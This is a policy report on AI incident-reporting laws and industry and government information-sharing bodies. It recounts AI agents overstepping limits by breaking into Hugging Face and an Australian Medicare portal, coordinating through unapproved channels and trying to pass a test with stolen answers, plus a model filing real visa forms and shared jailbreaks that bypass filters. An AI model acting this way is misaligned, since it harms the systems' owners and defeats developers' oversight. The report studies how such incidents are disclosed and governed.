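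New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. It is closer to California's law than the original version was, but keeps the 72-hour deadline, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein. Reports must contain the same four items as in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The table gives the maximum fines that Hochul announced when she approved the bill in December 2025. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can make rules to implement the law. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition of a critical safety incident.

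### Staged reports in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the EU's equivalent of frontier models, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

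The EU's code of practice defines that phrase in days. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Developers have ten days to report a death and 15 to report other serious harm. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risk. The reports must cover the chain of events, the people affected, the corrective action and the root cause, far more than California requires.

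Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they can show compliance by other methods (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, doubts whether this principle will hold in practice. SB 53 contains no such assurance and does not stop the attorney general from using a report as evidence.

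### The unfinished rule on infrastructure

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but companies have no duty under it until CISA issues a final rule. CISA sent one to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts the rule will take effect in early 2027.

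The 2024 draft covers 16 sectors, including information technology, and one security executive estimated that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply (Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026)). The largest AI developers would probably be among them. They would then have to report a serious theft of their weights within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, which would fill one of the gaps in California's law. But the duty falls on the company that experiences an incident, so if a developer's model broke into another company's servers, the victim would have to report it and the developer might not have to.

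Unlike the state AI laws, the 2022 law also generally bars regulators from punishing a company on the basis of information they obtained solely from its report to CISA. The FAA gives similar use immunity to pilots who report to NASA.

### When a rival's warning leads to a report

Suppose company A sends company B a jailbreak through the Forum, and B finds that it works on B's model. B knows of a flaw in its product but has no evidence that anyone has exploited it. It has no incident to report under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and probably none under the EU's rules, because a serious incident there also requires harm.

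That changes if B searches its logs and finds that someone used the jailbreak in an attack that injured people. B has then discovered an incident and has 15 days to report it under California law, regardless of who sent the tip. The texts are less clear about when the reporting period starts if A's message already mentions the attack and B spends three weeks checking the claim. SB 53 counts from "discovering" the incident but doesn't define the word. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which describes the December 2025 version, says New York's 72 hours run from "determining that an incident occurred", which might help a company that checks slowly.

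The EU's code makes it harder for B to wait. Signatories must monitor outside sources, including media reports and incident databases, and give third parties a clear way to report incidents to them, so B would find it hard to ignore a message from a rival's security team.

A warning can also change what B tells governments when no incident has occurred. Normally every three months, large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. If A's jailbreak leads B to revise such an assessment, the revision belongs in the next summary. In Europe, signatories give the AI Office a safety report before they release a model, and B may have to update its report if the jailbreak undermines the conclusions. SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.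 If B has claimed that its filter stops requests for help with pathogens, it can't easily repeat the claim after A has shown that the filter can be bypassed.

### Sharing does not count as reporting

B must still report to the government after telling the Forum's other members. SB 53 requires a report to the Office of Emergency Services, and its duties add to those under other laws. A developer can comply by another route only if the office has approved a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter standards. New York's new office may also approve federal alternatives, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Under the draft infrastructure rule, a report to another federal agency can replace one to CISA if the two agencies have an agreement.

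The reference to guidance documents could connect the voluntary and mandatory channels. If a federal agency published voluntary standards for reporting AI incidents to it, California could accept them in place of its own. A developer that chose the federal standards would break California law if it then failed to meet them. A private agreement like the Forum's can't qualify, even if its terms are strict.

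### Can an authority demand what companies shared?

SB 53 doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services the power to demand a company's messages to its rivals, but it doesn't protect those messages either. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has general powers of investigation. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). When he sued in November, his office said the company had still not answered detailed questions.

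In August, 15 other states told OpenAI to preserve everything "relating in any way" to the attack on Hugging Face, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported. On its face, that wording covers any warning about the attack that OpenAI sent to other developers. The states would still need to take a further step to obtain the material.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information and access to models. A confidentiality clause between two companies would not normally allow either to refuse such a request. CISA's draft rule includes a subpoena power and would require companies to keep records of reported incidents for two years.

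The 2015 Sharing Act's limit on regulators does not clearly protect a copy that an investigator finds in a company's own files. It is also unclear whether an authority could obtain all six members' warnings at once from the Forum. The AI laws don't rule this out, and a court would have to weigh the investigators' needs against the danger of copying a collection of working jailbreaks. Company lawyers therefore have some reason to worry that information their companies share may reach a regulator, although the law doesn't send it there automatically.

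### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and told the public the next day. In its statement, which KQED quoted, OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model".

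The public therefore learned of the breach from the victim, and five days later learned its source from OpenAI. No state AI law appears to have required either announcement. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53 (Mission Local).

Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found the answer less certain. Nobody was hurt, so only the item on deception could apply. The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which may count as deceiving OpenAI. The test was designed to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests may not apply. Arnold and Llerena considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest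 element to satisfy, because the damage was small and far from the mass harm the law describes.

The case for coverage may be stronger than they allow. Two of the three kinds of conduct that SB 53 says can create a catastrophic risk are a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The attack resembled both, though on a far smaller scale. Investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used a message board and 700 had joined the attack, and OpenAI referred to collaboration "through unapproved channels". If the agents used the board to escape monitoring, that would strengthen the argument about deception. The office's view is still the best available guide to how California applies its law, but it does not bind a court.

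Bonta's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, avoids this dispute because it alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, neither of which depends on SB 53's threshold. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quoted his claim that the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

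### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took much longer to disclose its agent's intrusion into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used government emails and text messages to reconstruct how the news travelled. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled those documents in parliament on 23 November.

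| Date in Australia | Who learned of the breach | How |
|---|---|---|
| **By 12 August** | OpenAI's security team | A review of past agent runs |
| **11 September** | Cybersecurity staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | A daily check of an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where OpenAI's email had arrived on 10 September |
| **15 September** | Australian Signals Directorate, the digital intelligence agency | Escalation, after staff confirmed the vulnerability |
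| **17 September** | Gallagher's senior advisers | A briefing from Services Australia's security chief |
| **19 September** | The prime minister's office | Gallagher's staff |
| **24 September** | The public | An announcement by the prime minister, Anthony Albanese |

The intrusion took place early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July, which the tabled documents contradict.

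OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence, as an outside researcher would under coordinated vulnerability disclosure. But OpenAI was also telling a government that OpenAI's own agent had broken into a government system. That news needed to reach people who handle intrusions, and an inbox for public tip-offs was a poor way to reach them. Australia's AI Safety Institute, set up in early 2026, heard nothing until 19 September.

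Albanese said he had told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company took "way too long" to give notice and did so in an unacceptable way. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law that OpenAI could have broken. Its data breach notification scheme covers personal information, and the government said the agent had accessed none. Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, but that question concerns the intrusion more than the late notice.

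### Testing both events against the deadlines

OpenAI would have had to report by the following dates if each rule had covered both events.

| Rule | Hugging Face, counting from 20 July | Medicare, counting from 12 August | Did the duty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, 15 days** | 4 August | 27 August | Not to Hugging Face, according to state officials; probably not to Medicare |
| **New York, 72 hours** | 23 July | 15 August | No, because the law was not yet in force |
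| **EU code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach** | 25 July | 17 August | Uncertain for Hugging Face; probably not for Medicare |
| **What OpenAI did** | Public statement on 21 July | Email on 10 September | |

OpenAI's public statement about Hugging Face, which was not a report to an authority, came before all these dates, and its email about Medicare came after them. New York uses the same definition as California, so neither event would clearly have required a report even if the RAISE Act had been in force.

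Whether the EU's AI Act required OpenAI to report these incidents is harder to judge. The Act excludes research and testing on a model before its release, which may exempt the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol may not be exempt if it was already on the European market, although OpenAI was testing it with some safeguards switched off. In any case, the Commission couldn't enforce the reporting duty until 2 August. It could by the time OpenAI recorded the Medicare intrusion, but the Act doesn't specify whether an incident outside the EU counts. The Australian government also described the impact as relatively minor.

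If the infrastructure rule had been final, it might have required Hugging Face to report to CISA, depending on the company's size. It would not have covered an Australian government agency.

These rules would have done little for Australia even if they had applied. Under SB 53, developers report to officials in California, but the law does not require them to tell the owner of a system their model entered. OpenAI could have reported the Medicare intrusion to California on time without telling the Australian government.

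### Was voluntary notice too slow, or would haste have been worse?

The Medicare case strongly supports the view that voluntary notice is too slow. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion at least 29 days before it wrote to Services Australia. The portal stayed online and unpatched until 15 September, so anyone else who found the vulnerability could have used it. The company's later conduct also suggests that it could have moved faster. In September it announced that it would publicly report incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they needed a minor investigation. Counted from 12 August, the longer period would have ended on 28 August.

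The Australian government was also responsible for some of the delay. Nobody at Services Australia saw the email for almost 36 hours, and the agency took until the sixth day to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. A legal deadline would have made the email arrive sooner, but it would not have gotten it to the right people.

There is also evidence that early reports would have been unreliable. OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", a volume that supports the Forum's warning against overly broad criteria. Gallagher said the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September. Albanese initially said the company's agents might have interacted with three other Australian websites, but his deputy, Richard Marles, then said this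 activity appeared to be "entirely normal" and involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI named its models as the source within a day of tracing the attack to them, but outside investigators didn't publish their account of how many agents took part until late August.

A short first notice, like the one aviation rules require, would have avoided most of these difficulties. To take the portal offline, Services Australia needed to know only which system was affected, what the flaw was and whom to call. Arnold and Llerena propose a similar approach for AI, at least where a rapid full report would interfere with repairs. Developers that follow the EU's code already report in stages.

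A short notice would not help with events below the threshold, and most changes proposed since July concern such events. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report loss of control and stolen models even when nobody was harmed, and would let governments warn other vulnerable companies. In August OpenAI called for California to amend SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits that description well, but in the passage Engadget quoted, OpenAI asks for a duty to monitor such conduct, not to report it. The Australian government is considering AI safety legislation for 2027 that could require developers to notify it directly.

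## Which other bodies exist or are proposed, and how do their mandates differ?

The Forum's six members share only with one another, and most reporting laws don't cover events in which nobody is hurt. Government agencies and other companies have launched or proposed bodies to fill some of these gaps. They handle different material. Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse, collects information about flaws in ordinary software. A group of technology companies has proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect information about failures of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own.

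| Body and founder | Mandate and information covered | Members | Legal protection | Relation to mandatory reporting | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative** (CISA) | Cyberattacks on AI systems and security flaws in them | Companies, US agencies, foreign partners | 2015 Sharing Act, for threat indicators and defences | Voluntary; legal duties remain | AI playbook issued January 2025 |
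| **AI-ISAC** (Trump administration) | AI security threats to critical infrastructure | Not settled | 2015 Sharing Act, for material that qualifies | Not settled | Announced July 2025; no launch date as of February 2026 |
| **Gold Eagle** (Treasury, CISA, Department of War) | Software flaws that AI has found | AI developers, infrastructure operators, open-source groups | 2015 Sharing Act; possibly contract terms | Separate; incidents go through existing channels | Launched July 2026 |
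| **SAFE** (Open Secure AI Alliance) | Agent failures and near misses | Open to developers, users, cloud providers, researchers and others | Confidentiality rules; the 2015 Sharing Act for some material | Members would owe reports to SAFE; legal duties remain | Draft published August 2026 |
| **Fusion center** (proposed by Rebecca Hersman) | Threats from misuse of AI, including classified intelligence | Government and frontier developers | Biological material would probably need a new law | Legal duties would remain unless Congress changed them | Proposed July 2026 |
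| **Standards Authority for Frontier AI** (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic) | Safety standards, testing and audits; no reported sharing role | Not settled | Ordinary antitrust law | Would write rules for incident reports | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |

### CISA's channel for attacks on AI systems

CISA wrote its AI playbook of 14 January 2025 for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a group in which the agency and private companies plan defences against cyberattacks. CISA asks partners to share information "early and often" because the causes of an AI system's security problems are hard to identify. Companies outside the group can email information to the agency, which accepts partly completed checklists.

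After analysing a submission, CISA may notify victims, expose the attacker's methods, or pass the information to other companies, US agencies and foreign partners, as far as the submission's label allows. The checklist includes a question about which external systems the AI model may have been able to reach directly, which became relevant about eighteen months later when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

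The playbook leaves out risks to life and health, so the channel is less useful when there has been no cyberattack. A developer could use the channel to report an attempt to steal its model, but not to warn that the model gives useful advice about pathogens.

### The center in the AI Action Plan

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the Trump administration called on the Department of Homeland Security to establish an AI-ISAC with the White House's cyber office and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Cybersecurity Dive, this would be the first ISAC devoted to a technology instead of an industry. AI companies would probably exchange warnings about threats such as autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in models, and brief the government, which could then alert other businesses. The center's stated purpose is to share information "across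 U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", so it is meant for hospitals and power companies as well as AI developers.

In February 2026 the center was still a proposal. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* quotes Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, on a "pre-decisional memo" with several options. He knew of no completion date. He wanted to avoid copying what private bodies already did, and to design the center well enough that companies wouldn't feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group" later. Companies have since started or proposed several groups. The administration's most visible work on sharing has been Gold Eagle and a White House task force.

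IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing information-sharing center, opposes a separate center for AI. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is only one of the tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up separate centers for phishing or malware. IT-ISAC's members already discuss AI threats in dedicated groups, and ISACs have trusted ways of exchanging sensitive intelligence with the government. The paper adds that if officials know of an AI threat, nothing stops them from sharing it today.

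IT-ISAC has a stake in whether a new center is created, since the center could compete with it for members. But its argument is convincing where criminals use AI against ordinary companies. A bank needs to know about a phishing campaign whether a person or a model wrote the emails. The argument is weaker for vulnerabilities in the models themselves, because most companies that use a frontier model can't repair it. A warning about a jailbreak needs to reach the model's developer, and the Forum already connects six developers.

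Another proposal might help settle whom an AI-ISAC would serve. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report urging the government to give AI that designation, with CISA as the lead agency. The month before, CISA had created a new framework of councils for government and infrastructure operators, outlined in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026). If AI were designated, AI companies might get a council of their own, but the councils advise CISA, and a company with a new jailbreak to pass on would need a faster channel.

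### Gold Eagle: flaws that AI finds in other software

Frontier models have become good at finding flaws in software. If five companies use them to scan the same popular program, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and the program's maintainers, who are often volunteers, may receive the same report five times. President Trump ordered the Treasury on 2 June 2026 to form a clearinghouse with other agencies and volunteers from industry to coordinate this work (Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

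The order allowed 30 days. The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July, 12 days late, under the name Gold Eagle. Its work runs roughly as follows, according to the legal news site Mondaq and a White House briefing:

1. A company whose AI model has found a flaw sends in the details.
2. Staff check that the flaw is real and that nobody else has already submitted it.
3. Engineers from government and industry decide how urgently it needs fixing.
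4. The clearinghouse discloses the flaw through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already uses for coordinated disclosure.
5. Participants prepare a fix and distribute it to the people who run the software, such as agencies and utilities.

Gold Eagle handles flaws that an AI model finds in someone else's product, such as a hospital's database, so its procedure does not cover jailbreaks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the clearinghouse more broadly, as centralising information on "AI-related vulnerabilities and threats", but the order mentions only software vulnerabilities. A developer that finds a flaw in its own safety filter would still have to use the Forum or private channels to warn its rivals.

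Gold Eagle doesn't handle incident reporting either, and Mondaq advises companies under attack to keep using the existing channels. The 2015 Sharing Act suits Gold Eagle better than it suits the Forum, because a flaw in a database is plainly a "security vulnerability" under the Act. If the Act lapses again, participants may have to rely on whatever protection their contracts provide.

It is unclear how many frontier developers take part. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, by CNN's Hadas Gold, reports that officials would not name the participants but described them as open-source software partners and infrastructure companies. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said they also include developers of open-source AI models, but he didn't name any. Funding is also uncertain.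 The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing funds and that the Treasury did not specifically request any for the clearinghouse in 2027.

Andersen, who was acting director of CISA by August, told a security conference that organisations needed "ruthless prioritization" because AI was finding flaws at unprecedented speed. Gold Eagle's main difficulty may therefore be fixing the flaws reported to it. The Forum has more reason to worry about whether companies will share information.

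Industry has a parallel effort called Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source projects, announced on 25 June. Akrites has a shared response team and a single disclosure process for flaws in critical open-source software. Every Forum member except Meta joined at launch, along with banks and security firms.

### SAFE and failures that no patch can fix

SAFE would cover what AI agents do. Its backers published a draft on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI said its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters. None of the five belongs to the Forum, but all are members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 organisations that Nvidia had led.

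Under the draft, members would agree to report an incident if an AI system does any of the following without permission, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026):

- enters or exploits another organisation's system
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't be there.

Members would also report certain near misses. They would have to preserve the evidence, including the prompts, the record of the agent's actions, and the permissions and passwords it held. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft sets deadlines, such as 72 hours for notifying customers. Analysts would look for failures that recur across companies, and SAFE could then publish tests or detection rules that anyone could use.

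Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that coordinated vulnerability disclosure works badly for incidents involving AI agents because there may be nothing to patch. An agent may enter a system through access that someone left open, then behave differently when its developer repeats the test. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable material to share, since nobody publishes a report about an agent that tried to cross a boundary and failed.

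The Linux Foundation compares SAFE with NASA's aviation reporting system, but that system is voluntary and excludes accidents. SAFE's members would promise to report certain events, including harmful ones, by fixed deadlines. SAFE would combine information sharing with private incident reporting, enforced by a membership agreement instead of a law. Members would still have to file any report that the law requires.

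Prompt notice to affected organisations, one of SAFE's main principles, could have helped Services Australia. California's law doesn't require such notice. But OpenAI would have had to be a member of SAFE, and the rules would have had to say when the deadline started.

The draft would admit government agencies as "non-controlling observers". Companies would have little to fear if officials saw only findings about recurring failures, but if officials could read individual reports, a company's lawyers might treat a report to SAFE as a report to the government.

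The drafters also need a workable definition of a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents but acknowledges that its definition may not be usable. An agent that tries a wrong password might qualify, and a large developer could have millions of such events in its logs. If the definition is too loose, companies could choose to report the cases that make them look good.

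In September, Nvidia stepped back and the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation as a neutral host. Techzine then still described SAFE as something the alliance was expected to produce.

### A standards body with no reported sharing role

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that they are modelling it on FINRA, the regulator that oversees American brokers. FINRA is a private organisation supervised by a federal agency. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies intend to go ahead without government oversight. They hope to launch the body by early 2027, under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

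The Chinese journalist 李 gives the fullest account of SAFA's planned functions in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify what developers' earlier voluntary promises require, and accredit auditors. None of this involves passing a jailbreak from one company to another, but the incident-reporting rules could make sharing easier because the Forum and SAFE could adopt the same definitions.

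The companies have not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, as CAISI already does. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body backed by the US government, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The White House considered a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it. 李 also reports fears that SAFA could shut competitors, especially developers of open-source models, out of standard-setting. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, since companies and policymakers sometimes create organisations in response to public concern.

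The three companies also have a looser safety collaboration, which had been running for several weeks by mid-September. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, compared it to safety cooperation between airlines and manufacturers, and said that collective safety outweighed the need for an antitrust exemption. In the remarks reported by Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, he doesn't mention exchanging jailbreaks or threat indicators. The collaboration may include some information sharing, but it is not evidence of a new channel for it.

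Kitson also describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would matter more to the Forum, a limited antitrust exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. The senators have reportedly had it added to a defence bill. If it stays in the final text, it could cover the biological test results that probably fall outside the 2015 Sharing Act.

### The White House designs its own process

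In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing could not load a practice copy of a US government form, so it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of designing the disclosure process.

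On 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for developers both to report safety incidents and to exchange information about cybersecurity, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. If the standards become formal federal guidance and are strict enough, they could also satisfy California's law.

The task force has also moved from threats to incentives. In October it warned of unspecified consequences for companies that failed to report. A month later, to encourage reporting, its officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The proposal resembles the FAA's original, broader waiver for pilots, but it wouldn't stop a state from suing, as California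 has done.

CISA, the agency with the most experience of this kind of exchange, has been missing from public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. On 3 December the administration and six companies set dates for hiring auditors and introducing internal controls, but the milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* include none for information sharing.

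### Bodies outside the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, gathers its own information by testing models. In August 2026 it reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The institute can alert every developer, including those outside the Forum, by publishing such findings, but only to problems that its own tests uncover. Its counterparts in other countries, including the United States, formed an international network in November 2024 to collaborate on testing methods. The members are governments, so a company can't use the network to warn a competitor.

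Some of the American efforts extend beyond the United States. Akrites includes the Swedish company Ericsson and Britain's Vodafone, and CISA may pass AI threat information to foreign partners.

### The case for sharing classified threats

All the channels described so far mainly carry what companies know. Intelligence agencies may know which foreign programmes are trying to misuse AI, and for what purpose. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an "AI threat fusion center" to combine the two kinds of information. Fusion centers are offices where staff from several organisations pool information that each would otherwise hold alone. Hersman formerly directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that counters weapons of mass destruction.

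Hersman starts from a dispute in June 2026. Anthropic had held back its Mythos model that spring because of its hacking ability, and gave selected defenders early access through Project Glasswing. On 12 June the government forced the company to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards. Anthropic objected that the trigger was a narrow, non-universal jailbreak. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game", in which the two sides had no agreed facts and made up the rules as they went along.

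A standing center might have settled part of this sooner by letting government and company experts test the jailbreak together and grade it on a common scale, like the one the Forum proposed in November. They might still have disagreed about the policy question of whether a jailbreak of that grade justified taking two models offline for 18 days.

Hersman thinks sharing information will be harder for biological threats than for cyberattacks. Cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable, and companies already have ways to share unclassified information about them. Biological attacks are rare, and much of what governments know about them is classified. Yet by 2025 a frontier model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test of laboratory knowledge, though she acknowledges that such a test doesn't measure the ability to build a weapon.

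Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign laboratory can't keep a particular pathogen stable in storage. Meanwhile, a developer sees an account asking its model a series of questions about drying and freezing samples. The questions look harmless to the developer, and the agency never sees them. If the agency told the developer about the laboratory's storage problem, the developer could look for such accounts and tighten its filter on that one subject without blocking biology students in general.

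Hersman writes that no established mechanisms exist for this kind of exchange between government and industry in biology. That is a little too strong, since many developers have voluntary channels to CAISI, but those channels were not built around classified threats. She cites three think tanks with related ideas:

- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants the government to designate a "federal fusion point for AI risk information".
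- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues for sharing national-security intelligence with frontier developers.
- The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) recommends more information sharing with the AI industry.

The government already has part of the authority it would need. Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". It also provides for developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. A company would learn from the assessments what its model can do, but not who is trying to misuse it. A separate presidential memorandum of 5 June directs intelligence and defence officials to help companies secure advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says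 this help could include sharing information.

### Duplication, secrecy and distrust

The simplest objection is that too many bodies already exist. Suppose a developer's agent, during a test, finds an unknown flaw in a hospital's database software and uses it to break in. The flaw could be reported to Gold Eagle or Akrites, the agent's behaviour to SAFE, and the model's hacking ability to the Forum. CISA would want to hear about the break-in, and a state or EU authority might require a report. The same few security engineers would probably have to write all of these reports while repairing the damage.

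Most of these submissions would contain different information, so merging the bodies would save less work than it seems. A database maintainer, for example, needs to see the flaw but not the agent's test scores. The main overlaps are between Gold Eagle and Akrites, which both coordinate repairs to open-source software, and between an AI-ISAC and the existing centers. A fusion center would add something new only if it provided intelligence that companies can't get elsewhere. Common definitions and a single form would reduce the engineers' work more than merging bodies or adding another center would.

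Secrecy creates practical problems and weakens accountability. A company's staff need security clearances to receive classified information, and cleared staff can't share it with the colleagues who train the filter. A filter trained on a secret could also reveal it if outsiders noticed that the model had started refusing questions about one obscure technique. Agencies can prepare unclassified summaries, but these take time and may omit useful details. The Congressional Research Service also warns that storing sensitive details of models and threats in federal systems would attract attackers. The public could not judge whether the exchange worked or whether officials favoured certain companies.

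Distrust may be the hardest obstacle to overcome. Hersman describes the government's conduct in June as seemingly "punitive and arbitrary", and concludes that the two sides need more contact. A company's lawyer could conclude the opposite, because Anthropic had just lost its two best models for more than two weeks over a jailbreak. Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the takedown. The order does not authorise any licensing requirement for AI models, but it leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the government used export controls against Anthropic.

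Officials could not credibly promise never to act on shared information, because they could hardly ignore an imminent attack if they learned of one. NASA makes no such promise about crimes and accidents, and pilots know this before they file. A fusion center could likewise list in advance the findings officials could act on, so that a company would know before sharing a jailbreak whether doing so put its product at risk.

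## Does the sharing work, and who is left out?

Another sharing body would be easier to justify if the existing ones had a good record. Almost all the public evidence about the Forum's record comes from the Forum itself, and that evidence contains no figures.

### What the Forum has shown

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum said that shared information had "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer. In May it went further and said the information had "led to" concrete improvements. Neither document gives counts, response times, named fixes or an outside review. Meserole didn't offer Congress any such evidence in June.

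The Frontier Model Forum's annual report gives the value of the Forum's research grants, the number of recipients and even the number of questions in one biology test, but the page on information sharing lists the three categories without any numbers. The agreement was only about nine months old at the time, so there may have been little to count.

The Forum has a good reason not to describe individual fixes, because an attacker could try the same technique on a company that hasn't yet repaired its model, but that risk doesn't explain why it can't publish totals.

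The clearest public sign of cooperation is the Frontier Model Forum's scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. In the Forum's announcement, Sarah Heck of Anthropic thanked security experts "across member companies" for putting it together, and four other members praised it. But specialists can write a common scale without sharing any new jailbreaks, so it doesn't show that members exchange them.

Membership doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the safeguards of an Anthropic and an OpenAI model held up in its tests, while those of a Google and an xAI model were broken cheaply. Google helped found the Forum, and xAI isn't a member. Four models are too few to show whether membership makes a difference, and Google's might have done worse without it.

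### Four companies, one evaluator

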